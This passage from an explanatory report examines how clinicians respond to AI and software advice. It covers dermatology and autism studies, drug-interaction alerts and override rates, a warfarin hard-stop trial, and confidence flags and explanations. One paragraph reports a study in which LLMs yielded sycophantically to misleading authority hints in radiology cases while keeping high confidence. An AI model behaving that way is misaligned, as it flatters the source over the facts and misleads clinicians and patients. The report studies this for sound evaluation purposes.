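Xu's dermatology experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, seems to support the opposite conclusion, that physicians can resist AI errors even outside their specialty. The details in the 2025 preprint suggest a more cautious reading. Zewe's MIT News article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "caught AI errors" while lay people deferred to them.

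The 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. When it explained its answers in words, lay people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on the photographs it got right and fell by 21.1 points on those it got wrong. If those effects stayed constant, lay people's overall accuracy would rise only when the AI was right more than about 61% of the time.

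The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of many skin conditions and had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. With an AI that was right about 79% of the time, their accuracy rose to about 33%. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors.

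But the physicians had few correct answers to lose. If they were right on their own in 11.5% of the cases that the AI got wrong, following every wrong suggestion would have lowered their accuracy by only 11.5 points. The limit was probably even lower, because images that mislead an AI may also be harder for people. The lay people were right about 70% of the time unaided, so their accuracy could drop much more.

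A change in accuracy also misses cases where physicians who were already wrong switched to the AI's wrong answer. If a physician replaced a wrong diagnosis of eczema with the AI's wrong diagnosis of psoriasis, their accuracy would stay the same. Counting how often physicians' answers matched the AI's wrong suggestions, as Cusacovich and colleagues did in Madrid, would be a more direct test.

Physicians' low unaided accuracy also complicates the proposed explanation. Xu told Zewe that clinicians catch a bad explanation from the AI because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. In this experiment, physicians' unaided diagnoses were usually wrong, so comparing them with the AI's answer might reveal a disagreement but could seldom show which diagnosis was right.

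A more informative comparison is with 320 medical students on the same task, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that medical training and experience affect reliance, but it doesn't show whether specialty does, because the comparison did not include a group of dermatologists. Less expertise in skin disease was associated with more deference to the AI, which is closer to evidence about expertise in the task itself.

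In that analysis, though, the measure of deference partly reflects diagnostic skill. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got no answers right when the AI was wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such images on average. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and was right about 11.5% of the time, would have a 69% to 78% chance of getting them all wrong and being classed as deferential. This overlap with skill also affects the study's finding that deferential participants were less accurate before seeing the AI's answer.

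Other dermatology research is also inconclusive. Xu and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 experiment by Groh and colleagues, who gave primary care physicians one of two AI systems. The difference in the physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin shrank with the better system, which was 84% accurate, and grew with the weaker one, which was 47% accurate. Xu and colleagues infer that physicians may adopt more of an AI's errors as it becomes less accurate, especially in difficult cases. This inference is hard to reconcile with a general ability to resist wrong advice. They also cite a 2020 skin cancer study by Tschandl and colleagues as evidence both that medical experience makes little difference and that experts use AI more carefully.

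### Finished training and autism referrals

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues, compares clinicians who had completed their medical training with those who had not. The 21 participants read case notes about children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For half of the cases, software underlined sentences that matched diagnostic criteria and suggested whether the child had autism.

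Participants were right in 62.5% of decisions when the software's suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong. The second figure is based on only 10 decisions.

| | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | No software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed medical training | 9 of 16 right | 4 of 6 right | 15 of 22 right |
| Still in training | 11 of 16 right | 0 of 4 right | 13 of 20 right |

Leroy and colleagues interpret the trainees' results as automation bias. The pattern is statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but one different decision by a trainee would have changed 0% to 25%. The 10 decisions also came from only two cases, and in one of them the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism. Even so, clinicians reached the right decision on that case in only two of six attempts with the wrong suggestion and three of six without the software,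 which makes it a poor test of whether the software misled them.

The results provide little evidence that correct suggestions helped. Participants were 62.5% accurate with correct suggestions and 66.7% accurate without the software, although the cases differed.

Completed training measures seniority. The participants ranged from medical students to practising clinicians and included trainees in developmental paediatrics, but the study did not compare autism specialists with other paediatricians. The preprint also cites a more relevant study of wound diagnosis, in which certified training and physician-level experience each reduced agreement with wrong AI recommendations but did not eliminate automation bias. If other tasks give similar results, some clinicians could learn to check an AI better without retraining in a whole specialty.

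### Do non-specialists gain most and lose most?

Researchers often say that people with less expertise gain most from correct AI advice and lose most from wrong advice. The evidence that they gain most from correct advice is fairly good. In the lung pathology trial, for example, junior pathologists gained much more than senior ones, although the two groups differed in seniority rather than specialty. Less expert people gain more partly because they make more errors for an AI to correct.

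Comparing how far accuracy falls when the AI is wrong can hide how much more often non-specialists abandon a correct answer. People can lose only the correct answers they would have given on their own, and specialists have more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-specialists are right in 40% of cases on their own and specialists in 80%. If non-specialists give up half of their correct answers when the AI is wrong and specialists give up a quarter, accuracy falls by 20 percentage points in both groups.

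| | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 40% | 80% |
| Most they could gain from correct advice | 60 points | 20 points |
| Share of correct answers lost to wrong advice | One half | One quarter |
| Fall in accuracy with wrong advice | 20 points | 20 points |
| Right after wrong advice | 20% | 60% |

The non-specialists are twice as easy to mislead, but both groups lose 20 points because the specialists had twice as many correct answers to lose. If the specialists gave up a slightly larger share of their correct answers, they would lose more points than the non-specialists while still being harder to mislead. This may have happened in Povyakalo's mammography analysis.

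Whether non-specialists "lose most" therefore depends on whether researchers count the wrong advice they miss or the correct answers they give up. In Gaube's first experiment, non-radiologists caught wrong advice less often than radiologists did, which is the clearest evidence that checking is worse outside a specialty. The experiment had no unaided readings, so it can't show whether non-radiologists also gave up a larger share of their own correct answers. Xu's physicians gave up almost no correct answers, but they had very few to begin with.

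Being a specialist is also far from sufficient protection, as the results for Gaube's radiologists and Dratsch's most experienced mammogram readers show.

### Comparing the same clinicians in two fields

These experiments all compared different groups of people, rather than the same clinicians inside and outside their own specialty, and the groups may differ in more than their knowledge of the task. Radiologists may be more used to disagreeing with a written report, or more comfortable with the image viewer. They may also have taken more care over a 15-minute online experiment about their own specialty.

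A better design would have radiologists and dermatologists judge both chest X-rays and skin photographs, with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. If each group caught more of the wrong advice in its own field, a general difference in caution between the groups could not explain the result. The researchers would also need to record how often each person had done each task, since specialists usually have more practice as well as more training.

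Without such a study, it is reasonable to conclude that internal and emergency physicians are worse than radiologists at checking chest X-ray advice, at least in online experiments. This justifies asking a radiologist to review difficult images when one is available. The experiments do not show how much a particular doctor's catch rate falls outside their field, or how much training would restore it.

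### Medication advice from another specialty

Prescribers regularly treat patients who take drugs that someone in another specialty started. A family doctor may treat heartburn in a patient who takes a cancer drug, and a surgeon may operate on someone who takes an antidepressant. Research on AI has focused more on diagnosis than on treatment. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and 26 concerned treatment decisions, a category that includes surgical planning as well as drugs.

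The earlier results on sepsis, antidepressants and prescribing errors do not show whether prescribers catch fewer wrong suggestions outside their specialty. Ong's study in Singapore covered many specialties but did not compare pharmacists inside and outside their areas of expertise. The chest X-ray results are a poor substitute for the missing catch rate because prescribers can look up much of what they don't know in a drug reference.

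Specialty may matter more for some parts of a medication check than for others. A family doctor can look up whether erlotinib interacts with an acid-reducing drug as easily as an oncologist can. But if an AI then recommends switching to a different cancer drug, the family doctor is much less able to judge that advice, because it depends on how well the tumour is responding and what the alternatives are. The doctor could confirm that the AI was right about the interaction and wrongly take that as a reason to trust its recommendation.

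The experiment by Vinas and colleagues comes closest to testing prescribing without specialist knowledge. In it, meaningless AI labels influenced physicians treating an imaginary disease. Real prescribers outside their specialty know much more about the disease than those physicians could, and they can phone the doctor who started the drug.

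## Do drug-safety warnings help prescribers catch errors?

Prescribers who don't know that two drugs interact can still avoid the mistake if their prescribing software warns them. Clinics and hospitals have used such warnings for more than 20 years, so we have much more evidence from everyday care about them than about LLMs. The warnings are about the prescription itself, unlike the confidence signals attached to some AI advice, which are about how reliable the advice is.

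### How an interaction alert works

When a doctor orders a drug, the software pairs it with each drug on the patient's current medication list and looks up the pairs in a database of rules. If a pair matches a rule, an alert appears. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with about 5,000 such rules in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. In a system like this, ordering clarithromycin for the man on simvastatin would bring up an alert that names the interaction and suggests what to do about it, if simvastatin is on his list.

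Each rule has a severity level, which determines how much the alert interrupts the doctor. The Harvard-affiliated practices used three levels.

| Level | Possible consequence | What the prescriber has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-threatening | Discontinue the interacting drug before going on |
| 2 | Serious injury | Cancel the order, or override the alert and choose a reason |
| 3 | Less serious | Nothing, because the warning does not interrupt the order |

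A level 3 alert only informs the doctor. A level 2 alert interrupts, but the doctor can select a reason such as "Will monitor as recommended" and continue with the order. A level 1 alert, or hard stop, blocks the order. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues, 2022) describes a gentler design used in Swedish primary care, in which coloured buttons appear on the prescribing screen. The button is white if the importance of the interaction is uncertain, yellow if a change of dose or timing can manage it, and red if the doctor should avoid the combination.

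*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity levels drug interactions should have or what to call them. One member of its expert panel argued that an interaction should count as more severe when a safer alternative is easy to use. By that standard, the warning about clarithromycin and simvastatin would be rated more severe, since azithromycin can often replace clarithromycin.

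### When the alert is wrong or missing

Lyell and colleagues tested what happens when prescribers get correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. In the study, 120 students in the last two years of medical school in Australia each worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case had a short patient history and a list of drugs to prescribe, one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient. The students had to leave out any drug they believed was an error, and they could open a standard drug reference at any time.

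In three of the cases, the software gave a correct alert about the unsafe drug. In another three, it gave no alert about the unsafe drug and gave a false alert about a safe one. In the remaining three, the alerts were switched off, and the students knew this. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the reference.

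| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the unsafe drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students left out the safe drug chosen for comparison | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Total prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced total errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. Most of the increase came from false alerts, which led students to leave out 205 more safe drugs than they did without alerts. Students also missed 118 more unsafe drugs, while their other errors, mostly copying mistakes, fell by 46. The totals come from unequal numbers of cases because the researchers excluded cases in which a planned interruption never happened. If all the errors came from the remaining cases, the increase per case was closer to 70%.

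Students missed the unsafe drug 77.8% of the time when the software was on but gave no alert about it, compared with 49.1% when they had no decision support. This is an omission error, since the students could have found the same information in the same reference. The missing alert may not explain the whole difference, because these cases also contained a false alert, and some students may have stopped looking once they thought they had found the error.

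These rates suggest that prescribers will catch more unsafe orders with an alert system than without one only if it flags more than about 41% of them. This assumes that prescribers miss 8.3% of the unsafe orders it flags and 77.8% of those it doesn't.

Harder tasks did not increase automation bias, although Lyell and colleagues had expected them to. Students had three drugs to prescribe in the simple cases and eight in the complex ones, which also included more symptoms, test results and other details. With incorrect alerts, students missed the unsafe drug in 79.2% of the simple cases and 75.0% of the complex ones. In some of the simple cases, the software interrupted students with a dose calculation that required them to find and remember three pieces of information. This made no significant difference either. The simple cases may already have been hard for these students, who missed nearly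 half of the unsafe drugs in them without alerts. After an interruption, students could also see the half-finished order on the screen to remind them where they were, and a busy ward offers less help of this kind.

Experienced prescribers would recognise more of the unsafe drugs from memory, so these rates may not apply to them. The students had also seen only a few alerts and followed about two thirds of the false ones, while clinicians who see alerts every day behave very differently.

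### Why students missed the errors

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) examined whether alerts had replaced students' own checking. They used a simulated system's records of when students opened the drug reference and for how long. They excluded cases with interruptions because the interruptions came while students were checking.

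In cases where students opened a reference, they spent an average of 34% of their time reading it when the alerts were off, 26.6% when the alerts were incorrect and 18.2% when the alerts were correct. Fewer students opened the entry for the unsafe drug when the software failed to flag it than when they knew the alerts were off. The alerts probably caused students to look things up less, since every student worked under all these conditions, with cases divided evenly among the conditions and presented in random order.

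Students who did not open the relevant entry made more errors when the alerts were incorrect. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that the reduced checking caused the errors. The evidence for this causal claim is weaker, because students who look things up may also be more careful or know more about drugs. The differences in reading time were also small. Students who missed an unsafe drug had spent 24.7% of their time on references, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it.

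Students often opened the right reference entry and still made the error. With incorrect alerts, 46% of students missed the unsafe drug despite opening the entry that would have revealed the problem, compared with 35% without alerts. Similarly, with false alerts, 45.9% of those who consulted the relevant entry still left out the safe drug. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing", and it resembles the case of the nurse at the dispensing cabinet, who saw a discrepancy and followed the screen anyway. A hospital that counts how often its prescribers open a reference would therefore overestimate how well they check.

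An earlier analysis of the same experiment, which the 2019 paper summarises, found that students who missed unsafe drugs experienced lower mental load than those who caught them. This is hard to reconcile with Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that high mental load produces automation bias. The students who missed errors may have put in less effort because they expected the software to do the checking.

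### What an override rate can and can't show

Hospitals can easily measure how often clinicians override alerts. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that prescribers are careless, as an invented example shows.

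Most alerts can be false even when the software catches most dangerous orders and rarely flags safe ones, because safe orders are much more common. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 drug orders carry a serious interaction. The software flags nine of those 10 (90%) and 89 of the 990 safe orders (9%). Of its 98 alerts, 89 are false, so a prescriber who judged every alert perfectly would override 91% of them.

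| Prescriber | Alerts overridden | Dangerous orders stopped | Safe orders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alert correctly | 89 of 98 (91%) | 9 | 0 |
| Overrides 89 alerts at random | 89 of 98 (91%) | About 1 | About 8 |
| Overrides every alert | 98 of 98 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys every alert | 0 of 98 (0%) | 9 | 89 |

The first two prescribers have the same override rate, but one stops all nine flagged dangerous orders and the other stops about one. An override rate alone therefore can't show whether a prescriber is checking. The prescriber with the lowest rate isn't the best either, because 89 patients would go without a drug that was safe for them or have to switch to another.

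A high override rate can still be a warning sign, because a system whose alerts are often overridden may cause alert fatigue, the decline in attention after many irrelevant alerts. The pharmacists in the Singapore study discarded most of an LLM's unfounded warnings, but they had 90 minutes for seven or eight cases. Someone with dozens of orders to get through may start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

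One sign of alert fatigue would be overriding serious and trivial alerts equally often. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from a single year. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts for reactions that were not life-threatening and 98.5% of alerts for life-threatening ones. They may have stopped reading the alerts, or the allergy records may have been poor, since many of the recorded reactions were itching or nausea, and nausea is usually a side effect rather than an allergy. Someone would have to review the patients to tell these explanations apart.

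### Were the overrides appropriate?

Tukukino and colleagues reviewed 274 older patients in this way, each taking at least two drugs, at two Swedish primary care centres. They found 405 interaction alerts. Two physicians read the patients' records and judged that only 35 of the alerts (9%) called for any further action, almost exactly the proportion in the invented example.

Most of the other alerts involved drugs that do interact, but the patient's doctor had often already dealt with the interaction. For example, calcium tablets reduce the absorption of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, but tests showed stable thyroid levels in half of the 12 patients who took both. All the patients with a yellow alert involving warfarin were already having regular blood tests. The software kept showing these alerts because it did not account for the monitoring. Some doctors may have arranged the monitoring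 because of an earlier alert, so the 9% may understate how useful the alerts had been over time.

The two physicians agreed on 86% of the alerts before they discussed them. Because most alerts needed no action, they would often have agreed by chance. After correction for chance, their agreement was only moderate.

Slight and colleagues studied overrides of level 2 alerts in the Harvard-affiliated practices, where a committee had already removed many unhelpful rules. Prescribers overrode about 60% of the alerts, a fairly low rate. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or a dangerous heart rhythm. Because the sample came from the most frequent overriders, the average prescriber may well do better.

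Prescribers do not always follow through after appropriately overriding an alert. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed that only 43 (35.5%) did so. Prescribers may often choose "will monitor" just because it is the quickest way to close the alert. Overall, they followed through in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides, so only 43% of the 496 overrides were both reasonable and properly carried out.

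Results looked better at a large teaching hospital, even though prescribers there overrode a larger share of alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 "very severe" alerts, of which prescribers overrode 88.2%. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Almost half of all the alerts were for one combination of two types of anticoagulant. Some alerts were false because the software checked for interactions over too long a period, so it could flag two drugs that a patient never took together.

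Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of interaction alert overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Differences between hospitals and in the experts' standards both explain some of this range. Two of the studies, including one by Slight and colleagues, covered the same three years. Prescribers overrode about 60% of interaction alerts in both, but reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate in one study and 12% in the other. Reviewers within each study usually agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied shared criteria consistently. Estimates of how often prescribers wrongly override alerts therefore depend heavily on the reviewers' criteria.

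### Do severity levels help?

If most alerts are irrelevant, one remedy is to make the important ones stand out. The Swedish results suggest that severity levels can help identify them. None of the 199 white alerts needed further action, compared with 31 of the 197 yellow ones (16%) and four of the nine red ones (44%). Hiding the white alerts would have roughly halved the total without losing any that needed action at that visit. Hiding the yellow ones as well would have left only nine alerts, but would have hidden 31 of the 35 that needed action.

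In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared alert data from two hospitals, one of which displayed alerts differently by severity. According to the summary in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with severity levels and 34% at the other.

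This is a large difference, but the study was a retrospective analysis rather than a trial, and two hospitals can differ in many ways. Clinicians may also have had no choice, given that the figure was exactly 100%. If the most severe alerts blocked the order, as level 1 alerts did in the practices that Slight and colleagues studied, clinicians had to comply whether or not they had read the warning, and the benefit would come from the block rather than from better attention. Severity levels help only if the ratings are right, and the teaching hospital's "very severe" category contained many false alerts.

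### The hard-stop trial

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a block on prescribing warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination greatly increases the risk of bleeding. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the alert in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. If a clinician ordered one drug for a patient who was already on the other, they saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The clinician could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

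The trial assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to the new alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk. The main measure was whether the clinician refrained from reordering the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians in the alert group did not reorder it after 57% of 194 alerts. Clinicians in the other group saw no alert, but the researchers recorded 148 occasions when one would have appeared, and clinicians did not reorder the drug on 13.5% of these.

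But the alert also delayed or prevented treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and one by three days. Before the trial, the hospital's ethics board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave half of the clinicians without it, but it considered these cases serious enough to end the trial early.

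Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the alert did more harm than good. The four patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. Nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled, so the alert's benefit is unknown. Still, the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so delays in four of them are a substantial drawback.

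The main measure had a weakness shared by many studies of alerts. A clinician who gave up on an urgently needed antibiotic would have counted as a success, because they did not reorder it. Clinicians can also obey a hard stop without checking whether it is right. The block prevents an error when the rule fits the patient, but it makes commission errors more likely when it doesn't, because disagreeing takes a phone call.

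The alert's effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end of the trial. This looks like alert fatigue, even though the trial added an alert for only one pair of drugs. Clinicians may also have learned when they could safely phone for an exception, which would be a legitimate reason for the decline.

### Fewer errors and less harm are different results

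Most of these studies measure what clinicians ordered. There is much less evidence on whether the software prevents harm to patients, which is why hospitals buy it. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review, searched for studies published from 1990 to the end of 2024 that compared care with and without interaction-checking software. Only eight qualified, seven of them randomised trials, although the review describes the software as ubiquitous.

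Older reviews cited by Lyell and colleagues found that electronic prescribing with decision support reduced harm from drugs. These systems warn about drug interactions, but they also remove problems such as illegible handwriting, so their overall benefit doesn't measure what the interaction alerts contribute.

It is hard to show that alerts reduce harm, partly because an interaction usually causes no obvious harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 orders carry a serious interaction and that 5% of these lead to serious harm, or one harmed patient per 2,000 orders. If alerts halved the harm, a trial would need about 94,000 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of orders. Strom's trial covered 8,826 orders for its two drugs.

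Some researchers have instead looked for harm after overrides. The review by Poly and colleagues includes five such studies and lists all of them as finding more harm after inappropriate overrides. This suggests that experts can recognise risky overrides. It doesn't show how much harm clinicians would have prevented by following the warnings, since the patients in the inappropriate group may have been sicker or on more dangerous drugs.

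By contrast, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found no harm after clinicians overrode 43 alerts about drug combinations that the software classed as contraindicated. With so few cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 7%. They also found that a commercial system produced far more alerts and overrides than the hospital's older one, so changing supplier can undo years of work on reducing false alerts.

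### Filtering alerts with patient data and AI

Ordinary rules could prevent many false alerts. At the teaching hospital, better handling of the two anticoagulants might have removed up to half of the "very severe" alerts. Software can also use more of the patient's record. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial in which alerts about newer anticoagulants took account of the reason for treatment, kidney function and other drugs. Incomplete data caused false alerts in 16 of 243 cases (6.6%). This low rate excludes alerts that were technically correct but of no use to the prescriber.

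Machine learning could go further by estimating how likely each alert is to matter for a particular patient. An LLM could also read clinical notes, where a doctor may have written that the patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. The 2026 drug allergy study similarly uses statements that a patient has tolerated a drug to identify false alerts. Such statements are less reassuring for interactions, because a patient who has tolerated a combination so far may be at risk once their kidneys deteriorate or their dose goes up.

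A filter also makes mistakes, and the prescriber can't see them. Suppose a filter in the 1,000-order example hides 71 of the 89 false alerts and one of the nine correct ones. The prescriber now sees 26 alerts instead of 98, and eight of them are correct. A prescriber who used to heed three of the nine correct alerts would have to heed at least four of the remaining eight for the filter to be worthwhile. That seems achievable if fewer interruptions make prescribers more attentive. But for the patient whose correct alert was hidden, the prescriber expects a warning and doesn't get one, which is the situation Lyell and colleagues tested.

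Developers might train the filter to hide alerts that clinicians are likely to override, because past overrides are the easiest data to collect. In the drug allergy data, a program that predicted an override every time would have been right for 98.9% of alerts, but it would have hidden every warning about a life-threatening reaction. A model trained on past overrides would also learn clinicians' mistakes, including overrides like the 158 that Slight and colleagues judged inappropriate. Expert judgements would be better training data, but developers would have to decide whose to use, since one group of experts approved 12% of overrides and another approved 68% of overrides from the same three years.

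## Do confidence signals, explanations and other warnings about the AI help reviewers?

Developers have tried several kinds of warnings about AI advice to help clinicians review it. If an AI suggests that a patient has pneumonia, for example, the software could show any of the following with the suggestion or in place of it.

| Kind of warning | Example | Does it vary from case to case? |
|---|---|---|
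| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check all results." | No |
| Stated average accuracy | "This system is right in 90% of cases." | No |
| Confidence signal | "Confidence in this answer: 62%", on an orange background | Yes |
| Explanation | A heatmap over part of the lung, or a paragraph of reasons | Yes |
| Withheld answer | "No suggestion for this patient" | Yes |

Developers call the last option selective prediction. The AI withholds its answer when its estimated confidence is low, and the clinician decides without it.

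A disclaimer or an average accuracy figure is the same for every answer, so it can't show a reviewer which answers to check. It may lead reviewers to check more carefully in general, which would help those who thought the AI was infallible. The students in Lyell's prescribing experiment had a general warning and still followed most of the false alerts, although they might have followed even more without it.

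### What makes a flag informative

A flag can direct a reviewer's attention only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The effect of a flag on the odds that an answer is wrong is:

odds for a flagged answer = odds for any answer × (share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged)

Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If the software flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, it flags 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones. A flagged answer then has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with about 5% (40 of 850) for an unflagged one. A reviewer with limited time should spend most of it on the 150 flagged cases.

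If the software flags 60% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones, it flags 60 wrong answers and 540 right ones. A flagged answer is then wrong 10% of the time, the same as an unflagged one. Although the flags vary from case to case, a reviewer who follows them does no better than one who picks cases at random. A disclaimer is the extreme case because it in effect flags every answer.

Confidence scores can fail to show reviewers which answers are wrong. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested how LLMs respond to misleading hints in dental imaging cases. When the hint seemed to come from an authority, the models' own confidence ratings did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Their confidence also stayed high while their accuracy fell. A coloured light based on those ratings would have looked much the same whether the answer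 was right or wrong.

### How flags could lower the catch rate

Even an informative flag can do harm if reviewers treat its absence as a sign that the answer is safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 40 of them without flags. With flags, they catch 70% of the flagged errors but only 30% of the unflagged ones, because they check unflagged answers less carefully.

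| Errors flagged | Flagged errors caught | Unflagged errors caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags in use | – | – | 40 |
| 20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| 25 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 40 |
| 60 | 42 | 12 | 54 |

If the software flags 60 of the 100 errors, reviewers catch 54, more than they catch without flags. If it flags only 20, they catch 38, which is fewer than without flags. When the software flags *f* of the errors, reviewers catch 0.7*f* + 0.3(100 − *f*), or 30 + 0.4*f*, so the flags help only if *f* is above 25.

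The result depends heavily on how many of the unflagged errors reviewers catch. If they still caught 40% of those, flagging any number of errors would be an improvement. The drop to 30% is invented, but some drop is plausible. Students in Lyell's study missed more unsafe drugs when the alert software was on but gave no alert for them than when it was off.

Some patients are worse off even when the flags help overall. When 60 errors are flagged, reviewers catch 12 of the 40 unflagged ones, but without flags they would have caught about 16, if all the errors were equally easy to notice. In the four extra misses, the software gave a wrong answer with apparent confidence.

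Flags on right answers can also do harm. If reviewers overturn 10% of the 90 flagged right answers in the earlier example, they make nine mistakes, which could cancel much of the gain from catching 14 errors. And a reviewer who finds that most flags are false may develop the same fatigue as a prescriber who sees too many drug-interaction alerts.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

An explanation takes more work to review than a flag, because the reviewer has to judge whether the reasons are good. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians can do this. In the study, 457 US hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was causing a patient's acute respiratory failure.

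Some of the AI predictions came from an ordinary model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased version gave high pneumonia scores to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. In principle, a heatmap could have exposed the bias by highlighting something irrelevant to pneumonia.

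Clinicians were right in 73.0% of their unaided diagnoses. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps recovered about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even the top of that interval would not make up for the 11.3-point loss.

The heatmaps didn't add much with the ordinary model either. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points when clinicians saw only its predictions and by 4.4 points when they also saw heatmaps. Explanations also made little difference to the doses doctors chose in Nagendran's sepsis experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

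A heatmap shows which part of an image the model relied on, but not whether the model interpreted it correctly. A model can highlight the correct area of lung and still mistake fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, and the heatmap would look just as reassuring as if the diagnosis were right.

### Three formats for a written explanation

Written reasons might be easier to check than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment on this with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases, most of which had a single CT or MRI image and a short description.

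The researchers randomised the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4 output in different formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the output. The last two rows of the table show ranges because the study reported separate figures for right and wrong explanations.

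| | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right (first on the list, for the ranked format) | 15 of 20 cases | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists' gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

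Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Accuracy with this format was also 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone. The paper concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The last row of the table does not support that conclusion very well. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, and about the same share when it gave only a bare diagnosis. The reasoning looks protective only when compared with the ranked list. Its advantage over the bare diagnosis seems to come from cases where GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 gave the right answer slightly more often with step-by-step reasoning, and radiologists followed those right answers slightly more often.

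The step-by-step format still did better than the others after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. But the format had no significant effect when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. That comparison left out many cases, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

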